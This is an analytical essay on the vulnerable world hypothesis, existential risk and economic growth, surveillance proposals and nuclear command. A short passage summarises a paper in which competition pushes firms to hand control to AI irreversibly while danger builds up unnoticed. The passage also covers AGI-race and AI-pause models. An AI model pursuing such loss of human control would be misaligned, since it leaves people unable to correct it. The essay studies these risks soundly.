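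In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each do a little damage because it benefits them. In the "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, and ordinary driving and farming heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of three.

In a Type-0 vulnerability, the damage is accidental. Bostrom imagines a physics experiment that unexpectedly starts converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" until the Earth is gone. Physicists have concluded that the chance of this is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 would yield four to eight megatons. It yielded fifteen, because they had failed to account for how much one isotope of lithium would add to the explosion. A disaster counts as Type-0 only if it comes from bad luck rather than competition.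 If the Manhattan Project's leaders had known of a 1% chance that their bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and had tested it anyway for fear that Germany would get there first, Bostrom would class the result as Type-2a.

Type-1 is the red button in millions of hands, as in Maunder's thought experiment, although each easy bomb destroys only one city. Type-2a resembles a button held by a few governments, each with a reason to press it. Type-0 is like an unlabelled button that people press because they believe it does something useful. Type-2b has no button, because no single person could do the damage or prevent it.

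### Leaving the black balls in the urn

Bostrom considers four routes to stability: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He dismisses a general halt to invention because it is hardly realistic and would leave humanity permanently stagnant, which he regards as an existential catastrophe in itself.

Selective restriction is more promising. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the defence arrives before the danger or soon after. For example, he would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power isn't worth an easier route to bombs. A scientist who makes a dangerous discovery brings it forward even if somebody else would have made it later, and a month's delay could matter if the danger lasts until a defence is ready. But delay can't solve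 the problem if the defence is impossible or far harder to develop than the weapon.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that the urn makes invention look far more random than it is. He proposes to map the space of possible technologies, find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to the way a mechanic can find a fault among a car's tens of thousands of parts because he has a rough map of how they fit together. Ćirković thinks technology must always be mappable in this way, since people develop it through steps they can describe and justify, usually starting from technologies they already have. He points to methods that forecasters already use for particular industries, such as patent analysis and structured surveys of experts.

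The proposal is sensible as a research programme, but nobody has seen a civilisation break down because of its inventions, so researchers cannot learn from past breakdowns the way a mechanic learns from broken cars. The steps leading to an invention are also much easier to describe afterwards. For example, a map of physics drawn in the summer of 1933 would not have included the chain reaction. Ćirković accepts that some effects, especially social ones, may be extremely hard to predict for a long time, but answers that experts have often declared things impossible shortly before someone did them.

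A good map would itself be dangerous, because it would show everyone where the black balls are. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can produce hazardous information. Nielsen compares recipes for ruin to the demons of folk tales, which people summon by saying their true names, because knowing that a recipe exists may be most of the work of finding it. Someone trustworthy would therefore have to control access to the map, which is the problem the map was meant to avoid.

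### Why better motives rarely suffice

One objection to the argument is that hardly anybody wants a global catastrophe. Most terrorists use violence to achieve some other goal, so governments can sometimes deter or bargain with them. People who want destruction for its own sake are much rarer, and critics expect them to be less competent and less well connected. Terrible attacks already look feasible but seldom happen, so either they are harder than they seem, would-be attackers are less able, or existing precautions work.

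This is reasonable for present technology, but the first two explanations would not apply to a Type-1 vulnerability, which by definition makes the attack easy even for incompetent people. The third depends on the police having had few capable suspects to deal with. Bostrom adds that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist network al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 in a population of eight billion, belongs to a group that no punishment would deter from such an attack.

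The two-parameter survival model shows that a civilisation can be destroyed quickly even if each holder is very unlikely to press the button. If a million holders each have a one in a million chance of pressing it in a given year, the median survival time is 0.7 years. A programme of moral improvement that cut this chance by 99% would be more successful than any in history, but would raise the median only to 70 years.

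Bostrom makes the point in a different way. He estimates that halving the residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only about 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. Given something that lets an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks it might be about equally likely to let that person kill a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed to kill 15% of humanity then varies enormously:

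| Deaths one attacker can cause | Attackers needed to kill 1.2 billion |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 |
| 10 million | 120 |
| 100 million | 12 |
| 1 billion | 2 |
| Everyone | 1 |

If 8,000 people would attack and each would succeed once, all five technologies would lead to devastation. Halving the residual to 4,000 people would not change this. Cutting it by 99%, to 80 people, would prevent devastation from the first two technologies but not the other three. Bostrom's figure of 5% or 10% allows for further uncertainty, including about the size of the residual. On a logarithmic scale, a halving is three-tenths the size of a tenfold cut. If the number of attackers needed could lie anywhere in a range spanning three factors of ten, a halving would change the outcome in 10% of cases. If the range spanned six factors of ten, it would do so in 5%.

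Better motives help more when few people have access. A new technology may need special equipment at first, so that for several years only the staff of certain laboratories could misuse it. Screening those staff could give other defences time to develop. Motives also matter greatly in Type-2a, where the holders are a handful of states. Bostrom remarks that a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the countries involved felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. In the survival model, the same cut in P gives the same proportional gain however many holders there are, but ten governments are easier to identify and influence than a million strangers.

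In Type-2b the change would have to reach ordinary people everywhere. Bostrom imagines an act that saves each person who does it a fraction of their annual income, but devastates civilisation if half of humanity does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% would tempt half the world. If people became so much more altruistic that it took a 2% saving to tempt half of them, this would prevent disaster only where the saving was between 1% and 2%.

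Ćirković accepts most of this framework but complains that Bostrom treats the residual as a fixed quantity and says little about how people join it. He proposes that totalitarianism, meaning both repressive regimes and the ideologies behind them, creates a significant part of it. His example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and the authorities brand her a traitor. She comes to despise humanity, and when she receives a message from another planet years later, she invites its inhabitants to invade. If such cases are common, heavy surveillance could increase the number of people who want to destroy the world, which would seem to justify even heavier surveillance.

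A novel is weak evidence about how many people follow this path, and in the same novel her chief collaborator is an American billionaire who reached the same conclusion through radical ecology. The feedback would also have to be very strong to defeat the purpose of surveillance. If surveillance stopped nine attacks out of ten, the number of attempts would have to grow tenfold before the risk returned to its old level. Ćirković's policy is still attractive, because reducing totalitarianism is worth doing for other reasons. He claims only that it could give us more time, not that it would remove the danger.

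### The High-tech Panopticon

For Type-1 vulnerabilities, Bostrom turns to policing that can stop nearly every attack before it happens. He illustrates this with the High-tech Panopticon, in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones continuously send encrypted video and audio to computers that classify what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the recording and can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors are watching. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name deliberately, to remind readers of all the ways such a system could be used.

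Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about US$140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He doesn't claim that anyone could build the system for that today. He thinks it might even save money at that price, because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and reduce spending on courts and prisons.

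The required reliability is more daunting than the price. If 8,000 people each tried once to release a disease that could end civilisation, the system could miss only about one attempt in 76,000 to have a 90% chance of stopping them all. It would also have to leave innocent people alone, and wrongly flagging one person in 100,000 each day would produce 80,000 daily false alarms. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners if there were 8,000 plotters.

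Critics object to the surveillance system even if good people run it. New ideas usually begin in private, and people who know someone may be watching tend to keep to safe opinions. A government that trusts the system may also neglect its other defences and be unprepared when the system fails. Bostrom concedes much of this. He writes that people might become guarded and bland, that an intolerant majority could leave dissenters nowhere to hide, and that despots would find it easier to prevent rebellion.

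The disagreement is sharper over the lower crime rate, which Bostrom counts as a benefit. His argument supports only the ability to suppress acts that almost everybody condemns, such as destroying a city. But the same tags would also detect peaceful protest, which is a crime in many countries. Once a government has paid for the equipment, extending it to another offence costs very little, so only the law or the character of the officials would limit its use.

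Critics also point out that surveillance isn't the only defence against an engineered disease. Cheap vaccines, good masks or stronger immune systems might work as well. Bostrom's defenders reasonably reply that a disease vaccines could control would not be a Type-1 vulnerability, because the term covers only technologies that devastate a semi-anarchic world despite the ordinary defences. However, this reply comes close to making the need for extreme policing true by definition. Critics and defenders can still disagree about whether any real technology fits the description, and nobody can settle that in advance.

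If Bostrom is right about timing, this uncertainty is dangerous. A blogger could publish a recipe for mass destruction tomorrow, leaving the authorities days or even hours to respond, while the Panopticon would take many years to build. To stop some black balls, it would have to exist before anybody knew it was necessary. Bostrom suggests building the system and leaving most of it switched off. He accepts that this would create a "turnkey totalitarianism" that a later government might activate, but argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic.

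His defenders complain that critics mistake this analysis for a recommendation, and they are largely right. Bostrom says that the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger policing and governance, and that the strength of this reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He says he offers no judgement on the overall balance and left out most of the opposing arguments because they are already well known. The misreading is understandable, though, because the policy summary at the start of the paper states that a general defence against easy mass destruction would need real-time worldwide surveillance.

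### The state as a dangerous holder

Maxwell Tabarrok raises a more serious objection. He argues that the surveillance state would itself increase the risk of catastrophe. Governments have carried out many of the deadliest acts in history against their own people. A world surveillance state would have to stay in power to do its job, so it would have a reason to crush opponents, hold back any invention that might strengthen them, and look for more powerful weapons of its own. It might end up seeking the civilisation-destroying technologies it was meant to guard against.

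Bostrom gives some support to this objection in his notes. He grants that better policing or stronger governance could raise civilisation's total vulnerability, and he describes a special case of Type-2a in which regimes cause the devastation by killing their own populations. Today a ruler who did this would usually provoke revolts and wreck the economy. Machine police and robot workers could remove both restraints, although Bostrom thinks they would often also weaken the motive, since the ruler would be secure and rich without killing anyone.

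If no defence against a black ball is possible, the surveillance can never end. Even if the chance of a tyrant or a fanatical faction capturing the system were only 0.1% a year, it would come to 63% over a thousand years. A captured system would be unusually hard to win back, because it is designed to detect people preparing to do something forbidden. A calculation that counts only the attacks prevented is therefore incomplete. Whether surveillance would make matters worse overall depends on how the yearly risk of capture compares with the yearly risk of a black ball catastrophe, and nobody knows either figure.

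Policing within countries does little about Type-2a, where states are the danger. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on the modern state's power to tax, conscript and persuade its people, so stronger control at home might make wars between states worse. He proposes global governance strong enough to forbid all states from using the dangerous technology. It could order states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check, or keep its own arsenal in case a state cheated. It could also force a reluctant state to monitor its citizens, since a disease that could kill billions might come from a single unpoliced country.

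Bostrom calls the solution "trivial" once effective global governance exists, but critics reply that a government with the power to solve a problem may not use it. Governments could easily stop subsidising fossil fuels and wasteful farming, but many continue because the subsidies benefit well-organised groups. Specifying that governance is "effective" assumes that this difficulty has already been overcome. Bostrom does acknowledge elsewhere that a world government might drift from the public interest, and that its capture by a pernicious ideology could permanently end political progress.

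Bostrom's case for acting early rests partly on the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, and the world spent more than ten trillion dollars on nuclear weapons, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. If states could not solve a problem that obvious, he doubts they would quickly solve a harder one. He also cites a success, the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that dealt with damage to the ozone layer.

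The hypothesis does not require the authority to be legitimate. Bostrom writes that, in theory, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everybody else would be sufficient. This explains who can stop the button from being pressed but leaves open who has the right to hold that power.

### Surveillance with guarantees

Nielsen is very reluctant to accept the Panopticon and suspects that there are alternatives, but he thinks the idea shouldn't be dismissed reflexively. He asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people have today. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, including mathematical proofs where they apply and practical safeguards where they don't. He proposes this as a research goal and doesn't have a design.

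Nielsen is hopeful mainly because so few people have tried to design surveillance that resists abuse. Governments have usually built it to protect the regime, with little outside oversight and no competition, so some of the worst abuses may have fairly simple remedies. He also observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about a typical citizen, and has done surprisingly little harm with it. This comparison is weak, as he partly recognises, because Apple has no power of life and death over its customers, who can also switch to another company's phone. Nobody could leave a worldwide surveillance system, and Nielsen himself describes surveillance as naturally a monopoly, so it would be hard to use competition as a safeguard.

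Bostrom sketches some mechanisms that such a system might use. Under "structured transparency", several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. In another variant, software would send an anonymous recording of anything suspicious to a hundred randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities would receive the identifiable version only if at least ten of them thought it deserved investigation. If the citizens judge independently and an innocent recording looks suspicious to 2% of people, about one in 29,000 such recordings would reach the authorities. At 5%, about one in 35 would. The protection therefore depends heavily on how easily the public becomes suspicious, and fear after an attack would affect all hundred citizens at once.

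These devices are technical locks, so a government that controls or can replace all the independent parties can open the system whenever it likes. Bostrom says we need further study to know whether such safeguards are achievable in practice.

In the meantime, Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures. Governments could track dangerous biological materials and equipment, check the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories, and have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that customers don't need their own machines. Many opponents of the Panopticon could accept such measures because they restrict few people. Bostrom warns that they would cover only some of the possible black balls, and perhaps only for a time. They would not protect against one that needed only glass, metal and a battery.

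## Whether growing richer and more capable can lower the risk

Bostrom's urn model gives no reason to expect a civilisation to become safer as it develops more technologies. Some economists think it might, because technology also produces defences and wealth, and a richer society may choose to spend more on staying alive. If they are right, growth could bring a civilisation out of danger, and slowing growth might leave it in danger for longer.

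### How fast the hazard rate must fall

A constant hazard rate, however low, makes catastrophe certain in the end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, work out what long survival requires instead. Let X be the summed hazard, which is the hazard rate added up over all future time. The chance that people never cause a catastrophe is

S = e^(−X),

where e is about 2.718. If X is finite, S is above zero. If X grows without limit, S is zero. The cumulative risk over all time is 1 − S.

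A hazard rate can keep falling forever and still fall too slowly. Suppose it starts at 1% a year:

| Path of the hazard rate | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | 10,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 0.005% | Almost 0 | 0 |
| Half as high after 100 years, a third after 200, and so on | 9% | 1% | 0 |
| A quarter as high after 100 years, a ninth after 200, and so on | 40% | 37% | 37% |
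| Halves every 50 years | 49% | 49% | 49% |

A civilisation with a substantial hazard rate today therefore has a long future only if it is in a "time of perils", a limited period of high risk after which it becomes much safer. Carl Sagan popularised the idea, and the philosophers Derek Parfit and Toby Ord worked out its implications. Ord thinks the danger arises because humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom.

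The value of reducing risk now depends on whether the risk will later fall. If it stays at 0.1% a year forever, civilisation will last another 1,000 years on average, and removing all risk for the next century adds only 100 years. But if the risk is 0.1% a year for just one century and a million safe years follow, removing that century's risk adds about 95,000 years on average.

### Risk per year and risk per invention

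Suppose a civilisation must pass through a dangerous period in which it has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year. If the period lasts 100 years, its chance of surviving is 0.99^100, or 37%. If it develops twice as fast and gets through in 50 years, the chance is 61%. Now suppose the danger comes instead from 100 inventions, each with a 1% chance of ending civilisation when somebody first tries it. The chance of surviving them all is 37%, however fast the civilisation develops.

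Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish "state risk", which builds up with time spent at a technology level, from "transition risk", which comes from developing something new. A nuclear arsenal is mostly a state risk, because somebody could use it in any year it exists. A physics experiment that might convert the Earth into strange matter is a transition risk.

If all risk is state risk, the total hazard is the hazard rate at each technology level multiplied by the time spent there, added over all levels. Faster development shortens the time spent at every level, so it lowers the total if the total is finite. If the total is infinite, a temporary acceleration leaves catastrophe certain and may bring it forward, but a permanent one can sometimes make the total finite, making long survival possible. Permanent stagnation always makes catastrophe certain, because the hazard rate never falls. Trammell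 and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably go wrong.

The case for stagnation depends on how much of the danger already exists. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, which Aschenbrenner posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as leopold (2019), presented an early draft of the theory, and a commenter called riceissa raised this problem there. Ord puts the chance that human activity causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 19%. riceissa estimated that excluding the risks that depend on future technology leaves between 0.3% and 4%. Trammell replied that Ord's figure mostly reflects developments expected later in the century. He guessed that if the present hazard is 1% per century,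 existing weapons and climate instability account for most of it, so a halt might lower it only to 0.8%.

Trammell's figure describes a halt's effect on the present danger, but anyone considering a halt also has to count the inventions it would prevent. Suppose that continued growth means one century with a 19% risk, followed by complete safety. A permanent halt that left the risk at 4% per century would carry less total risk for about 500 years, and one that left it at 0.3% would do so for about 7,000. Growth is safer over longer periods, but someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries could reasonably prefer to stop.

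Inventions may also be more dangerous when they come quickly, because people have less time to learn from one before trying the next. Suppose a civilisation needs 100 more inventions to become safe and faces a state risk of 0.2% a year. Suppose also that each invention carries its own 0.2% risk at a pace of one a year, and that this risk per invention doubles whenever the pace doubles.

| Inventions per year | Years to reach safety | Chance of surviving |
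|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 61% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% |
| 2 | 50 | 61% |
| 10 | 10 | 13% |

The December 2025 version of the theory allows for this. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, reproduces a passage in which the economists say that the safest growth rate may be finite, but is always above zero if there is any state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it doesn't show whether the world is now growing too slowly or too fast.

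The case for speed also assumes that weapons and defences speed up together. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, technology adds to the danger while safeguards improve on a separate timetable. Speeding up only the technology can then make the hazard summed over all time infinite rather than finite, which reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero.

### How wealth could buy safety

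Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason for the hazard rate to fall, using a model in which a planner decides how much output society gives up for safety. The equations and figures here come from the December 2024 version of their paper.

Let A be the technology level, measured as the most that society could consume, and suppose it grows at a constant rate g. The planner lets people consume a share x and gives up the remaining 1 − x, perhaps by paying for pandemic detection or banning profitable but risky processes. Consumption is

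C = A × x,

and the hazard rate is

δ = k × A^α × x^β,

where k is a constant that sets the overall level of danger. The exponent α measures how quickly technology adds danger. If α = 1, doubling A doubles the hazard rate unless x changes. The exponent β measures how well sacrifice works. If β = 2, halving x cuts the hazard rate to a quarter.

The model assumes that α is above zero and that β is greater than both 1 and α. Safety spending has diminishing returns if β is above 1. If β is also above α, a society would lower its hazard rate by holding its consumption constant and putting all further growth into safety. This second assumption matters because it rules out a technology whose danger grows faster than any spending can reduce it. One of Nielsen's dominant recipes for ruin could make the assumption false.

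The planner maximises expected wellbeing, discounting the future at a rate ρ. The wellbeing from consumption is

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ),

or the natural logarithm of C if γ = 1. Here C = 1 is the level at which living is no better than being dead, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, one more unit is worth 2^γ times less.

At first people are poor, and the planner gives up nothing, because extra consumption is worth more to them than extra safety. The hazard rate rises with technology. Later, the planner gives up consumption until the next small sacrifice would cost as much wellbeing as it is expected to protect. If v is the expected value of civilisation's future, this happens when

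C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v,

so

δ = C^(1−γ) / (β × v).

If γ is above 1, C^(1−γ) shrinks as consumption grows while v levels off at 1/(ρ(γ − 1)), so the hazard rate falls towards zero. With γ = 1.5, each fourfold rise in consumption eventually halves the hazard rate. The hazard rate therefore follows an inverted U, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with pollution that rises and then falls as a country gets richer.

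Long survival is possible in this model only if γ is above 1. At 1, the hazard rate falls too slowly, in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. Below 1, it settles at a level above zero. The economists think values above 1 fit the evidence on how people behave.

In their simulation, γ is 1.5, α is 1, β is 2, and ρ and g are both 2% a year. They chose the parameters so that the hazard rate would be about 0.1% today and begin to fall in about 25 years. With these values, civilisation has a 65% chance of long-term survival. Because they chose the timing, the simulation illustrates the mechanism but does not predict when the rate will fall.

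The hazard rate also declines slowly. In the model, it eventually halves only about every 170 years, so roughly nine-tenths of the remaining summed hazard comes after the peak. The share of potential output that people consume halves about every 58 years. Four centuries after the peak, society would spend more than 99% of what it could consume on safety. People would still consume far more than they do today, but it is hard to imagine a government persuading them to give up so large a share.

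### When faster growth helps

In the simulation, a sudden leap equal to ten years of growth raises the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Halving the hazard rate for the next eighteen years, and changing nothing else, would raise it by about the same amount.

With a planner, faster growth has a second benefit besides reducing the time spent at each technology level. If people expect faster growth, the future looks more valuable, so it is worth giving up more now to protect it. Growth can also be too slow. If technology improved in proportion to a power of time instead of exponentially, that power would have to be above five for growth to be fast enough under the values used in the simulation, even though technology would improve forever in either case.

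Several of these results do not depend on good policy:

| Result | Needs an optimal planner? |
|---|---|
| Long survival requires a finite summed hazard | No |
| Permanent stagnation with a positive hazard rate ends in catastrophe | No |
| If all risk is state risk, balanced acceleration lowers a finite summed hazard | No |
| The hazard rate rises and later falls as society gets richer | Yes |
| Long survival is possible if γ is above 1 | Yes |
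| Expecting faster growth makes society more careful now | Yes |
| Acceleration can lower transition risk even if inventions are more dangerous when they come faster | Yes |

The mechanism works at any ordinary discount rate, so the planner in these results need not care much about distant generations. The last result holds only after society has begun to pay for safety, and it depends on measures that cover many experiments at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases. Protective equipment doesn't qualify, because every laboratory needs its own.

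Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn against reading their work as a case against regulation, because in their model growth makes people safer largely by bringing severe regulation sooner.

### Jones on safety and growth

The economist Charles Jones had already studied the choice between growth and safety. In his 2016 "Russian roulette" model, each advance in technology carries some chance of catastrophe, however quickly the advances come. If γ is above 1, the best choice for a planner is to develop technology up to a certain level and then stop for good, because further consumption isn't worth the added risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner can reproduce this result as a special case of their own model. A permanent halt is safe in Jones's model because the model contains no state risk.

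In a more elaborate model, Jones lets inventors work on either ordinary technology or safety. Clancy (2024) explains in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that, in this model, a society shifts its inventors towards safety as it grows richer and accepts slower growth. The shift is larger if the value of extra consumption falls quickly as people grow richer. Growth is still good in this model, but it competes with safety for researchers.

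Clancy finds signs that rich countries have been making such a shift for decades. Health has taken a growing share of research and total spending, the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental regulations has risen sharply since 1970, and spending on alternative energy research has increased. This is decent evidence that richer people want more safety. But much of it concerns safety that people buy for themselves or their own country, whereas protection from extinction benefits everyone, including those who pay nothing.

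By Jones's standards, the world seems to spend far too little on preventing extinction. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the politician and economist Andrew Leigh, reports Jones's 2025 calculations for the risk from AI. In some versions, spending 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations count for nothing, and Jones's main version gives more than 8%. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly one-millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reasonably object that this omits the cost of regulations and of measures aimed at smaller disasters. But the true figure would have to be more than eight thousand times Ord's estimate to reach 1%.

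### Free-riding and rivalry

Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, made the most damaging objection to the early draft. In a passage another user quoted under leopold's post, he wrote that treating policy as one collective decision "is assuming away approximately all of the problem". A planner acting for all humanity would have spent nothing on nuclear arsenals and would have prepared properly for COVID-19 after SARS. Real decisions come from states that would suffer only part of the harm, and from politicians who worry about their own careers. States also accept terrible risks because they fear conquest, and they may still fear it however rich they become.

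Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse their results, but argue that slowing technology would lower the risk only if the policy failure were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth.

Their formulas give a rough estimate of the harm free-riding could do. Suppose that decision makers count only a tenth of the value of civilisation's future, as the government of a country with a tenth of the world's people might. They then spend on safety only until C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v / 10. The hazard rate still follows a Kuznets curve, eventually falling as consumption grows. But with the simulation's other values unchanged, the fall begins about 80 years later, from a peak about five times as high, and the chance of long-term survival drops from 65% to roughly 10%.

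Rivalry is harder to fit into the model. The planner can use output only for consumption or safety, but a state in an arms race also spends it on new weapons. If richer rivals buy more weapons, growth could keep raising the hazard rate.

Wealth may still make a difference in a race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In its model, giving every firm more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of AGI, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on which side of a cutoff the firms are on. The draft paper *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) finds that if racing raises the competitors' consumption, they eventually become rich enough to stop, though the outcome is often still inefficient. Shulman was therefore too quick to say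 that the level of consumption isn't key, but neither model supports relying on growth alone.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe a future in which wealth would come too late to reduce the risk, because AI could do every economically valuable task better than people. Firms might prefer to leave some decisions to people, but competition would force them to hand these decisions to AI, and Growiec and Prettner expect this transfer of control to be irreversible. The danger could then build up unnoticed and cause harm much later. The Kuznets mechanism would fail because people could no longer decide to spend their new wealth on safety.

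Growiec and Prettner find that a benevolent planner would pay a great deal to avoid this risk, and might refuse to develop such AI at all if some risk of extinction remained. This depends on wellbeing having an upper limit, which it does in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula when γ is above 1. If γ = 2, someone who consumes ten times the level at which life is barely worth living already has 90% of the highest possible wellbeing, so even unlimited wealth would not justify more than a 10% chance of death. If wellbeing has no limit, a large enough fortune can justify a much higher chance. The value of γ that makes a rich society careful therefore also gives it less reason to take risks for growth.

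### Is there a time of perils?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people have mostly asserted the time of perils hypothesis without a strong defence. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a forum post about his paper, he considers Aschenbrenner's 2020 model the best argument for the hypothesis but still finds the model unconvincing. In the model, consumption drives the risk, but the most worrying risks plausibly come from technological growth. If so, the model gives no strong reason to think that a society will reduce those risks as it gets richer.

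Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model withstands this criticism. It does answer the objection about consumption, because the hazard rate now rises directly with technology and the planner can still lower it. However, the model shows only that a time of perils is possible under certain assumptions, not that those assumptions hold in the real world, so Thorstad's complaint about the lack of evidence still applies.

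Clancy offers some evidence from a tournament in which experienced forecasters and subject experts debated long-term risks. Participants estimated the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster, meaning someone with a strong record on short-term questions, put the chance of this happening at 0.25% by 2030, 1.5% by 2050 and 4% by 2100. The median expert gave 1.22%, 8% and 10.25%. Converted into approximate yearly risks, these become:

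| Group | 2022–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Experts | 0.15% | 0.36% | 0.05% |

The experts' figures rise and then fall sevenfold, which is roughly the pattern expected in a time of perils, but the superforecasters' figures barely fall. Experts also expected the yearly risk from natural pathogens to fall after 2050, so they may just have been expecting better medicine. A disease that kills 1% of people would also fall far short of causing extinction.

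By Clancy's estimate, the experts put the yearly risk of extinction 140 times as high as the superforecasters do. In one version of his model, faster science does more harm than good if the experts are right and the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. If the superforecasters are right, someone would have to value the long-term future extremely highly to oppose faster science. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' estimate.

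### When safety takes time to learn

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner can lower the hazard rate immediately by giving up consumption. But reducing some dangers may require knowledge that nobody has yet, and money cannot always produce it quickly. Gan (2026) studies this problem for AI in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. People who propose slowing AI development usually promise both a ceiling on the chance of catastrophe in any month and a deadline that limits how far development can fall behind its full-speed schedule, so that a rival doesn't overtake.

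In Gan's model, a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research that makes its AI more capable, and safety research. Capability research creates transition risk, while running the current system creates state risk. Slowing down adds months of state risk without reducing the transition risk of each advance, so extra time helps only if the laboratory uses it well for safety research. Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

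Gan illustrates the problem with figures based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Without protection, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research must halve the hazard rate about 5.8 times. If the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so all the halvings take about 17 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the deadline is 12 months after that, at 30 months.

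If safety research were half as productive as assumed, the same work would take about 34 months, and the laboratory would have to break one of its promises. To keep both, it would need at least 57% of the assumed productivity, and more if it set aside any computing power for development.

Gan proposes that the laboratory first put everything into safety research and then follow the full-speed development path. Because the model assumes that computing power quadruples every year, a laboratory that starts a year late can follow the same path with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half, and can use much of the rest for safety. This strategy can guarantee both promises if productivity is at least 21% above the theoretical minimum. At that level, a version that puts all the spare computing power into safety research leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed.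 Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service, including everything they would have received in the first two.

The 75% is a forecasting group's judgement, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But in the model, a pause of fixed length can be very valuable or nearly useless, depending on how productive safety research turns out to be. A regulator who promises both a ceiling and a deadline without evidence about that productivity may find out too late that the laboratory cannot meet both.

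## What eighty years of nuclear weapons show

The hazard rates in the economic models were assumptions or forecasts. The best available check on them is the history of nuclear weapons, the closest thing to a red button that anyone has kept. Nine states own nuclear weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) release *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts the world total at about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, with between 2,100 and 2,200 of them on ballistic missiles at high alert.

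Writers imagined buttons of mass destruction before anyone had split an atom. In the 1890s a Parisian newspaper ran a skit in which Thomas Edison destroyed England by joining some wires and pressing "button No. 4". Real nuclear weapons have never worked like that. No president has a button on the desk, and a launch needs the cooperation of many people at several sites. States also keep the weapons to deter attack. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and starve many more, but there would probably be survivors. The nuclear record is therefore better evidence about how the holders of these weapons behave than about extinction.

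### Following a launch order

In the United States only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, a power that officials call sole authority. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, describes what would happen after a warning of attack:

1. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch almost instantly, and ground stations send the data to command centres in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon. Radars may confirm the launch about ten minutes after it happens.
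2. Officers start a conference call and bring in more and more senior people until they reach the president, who would have less than ten minutes to decide.
3. A military aide who follows the president everywhere opens the "football", a briefcase containing communications equipment and a book of strike options. The president can choose an option, ask for a different one or wait.
4. The president reads out a code from a card, the "biscuit". This proves the president's identity but does not arm anything.
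5. The command centre converts the decision into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the strike plan, the launch time, and the codes for authenticating the order and unlocking the weapons. This could take one minute.
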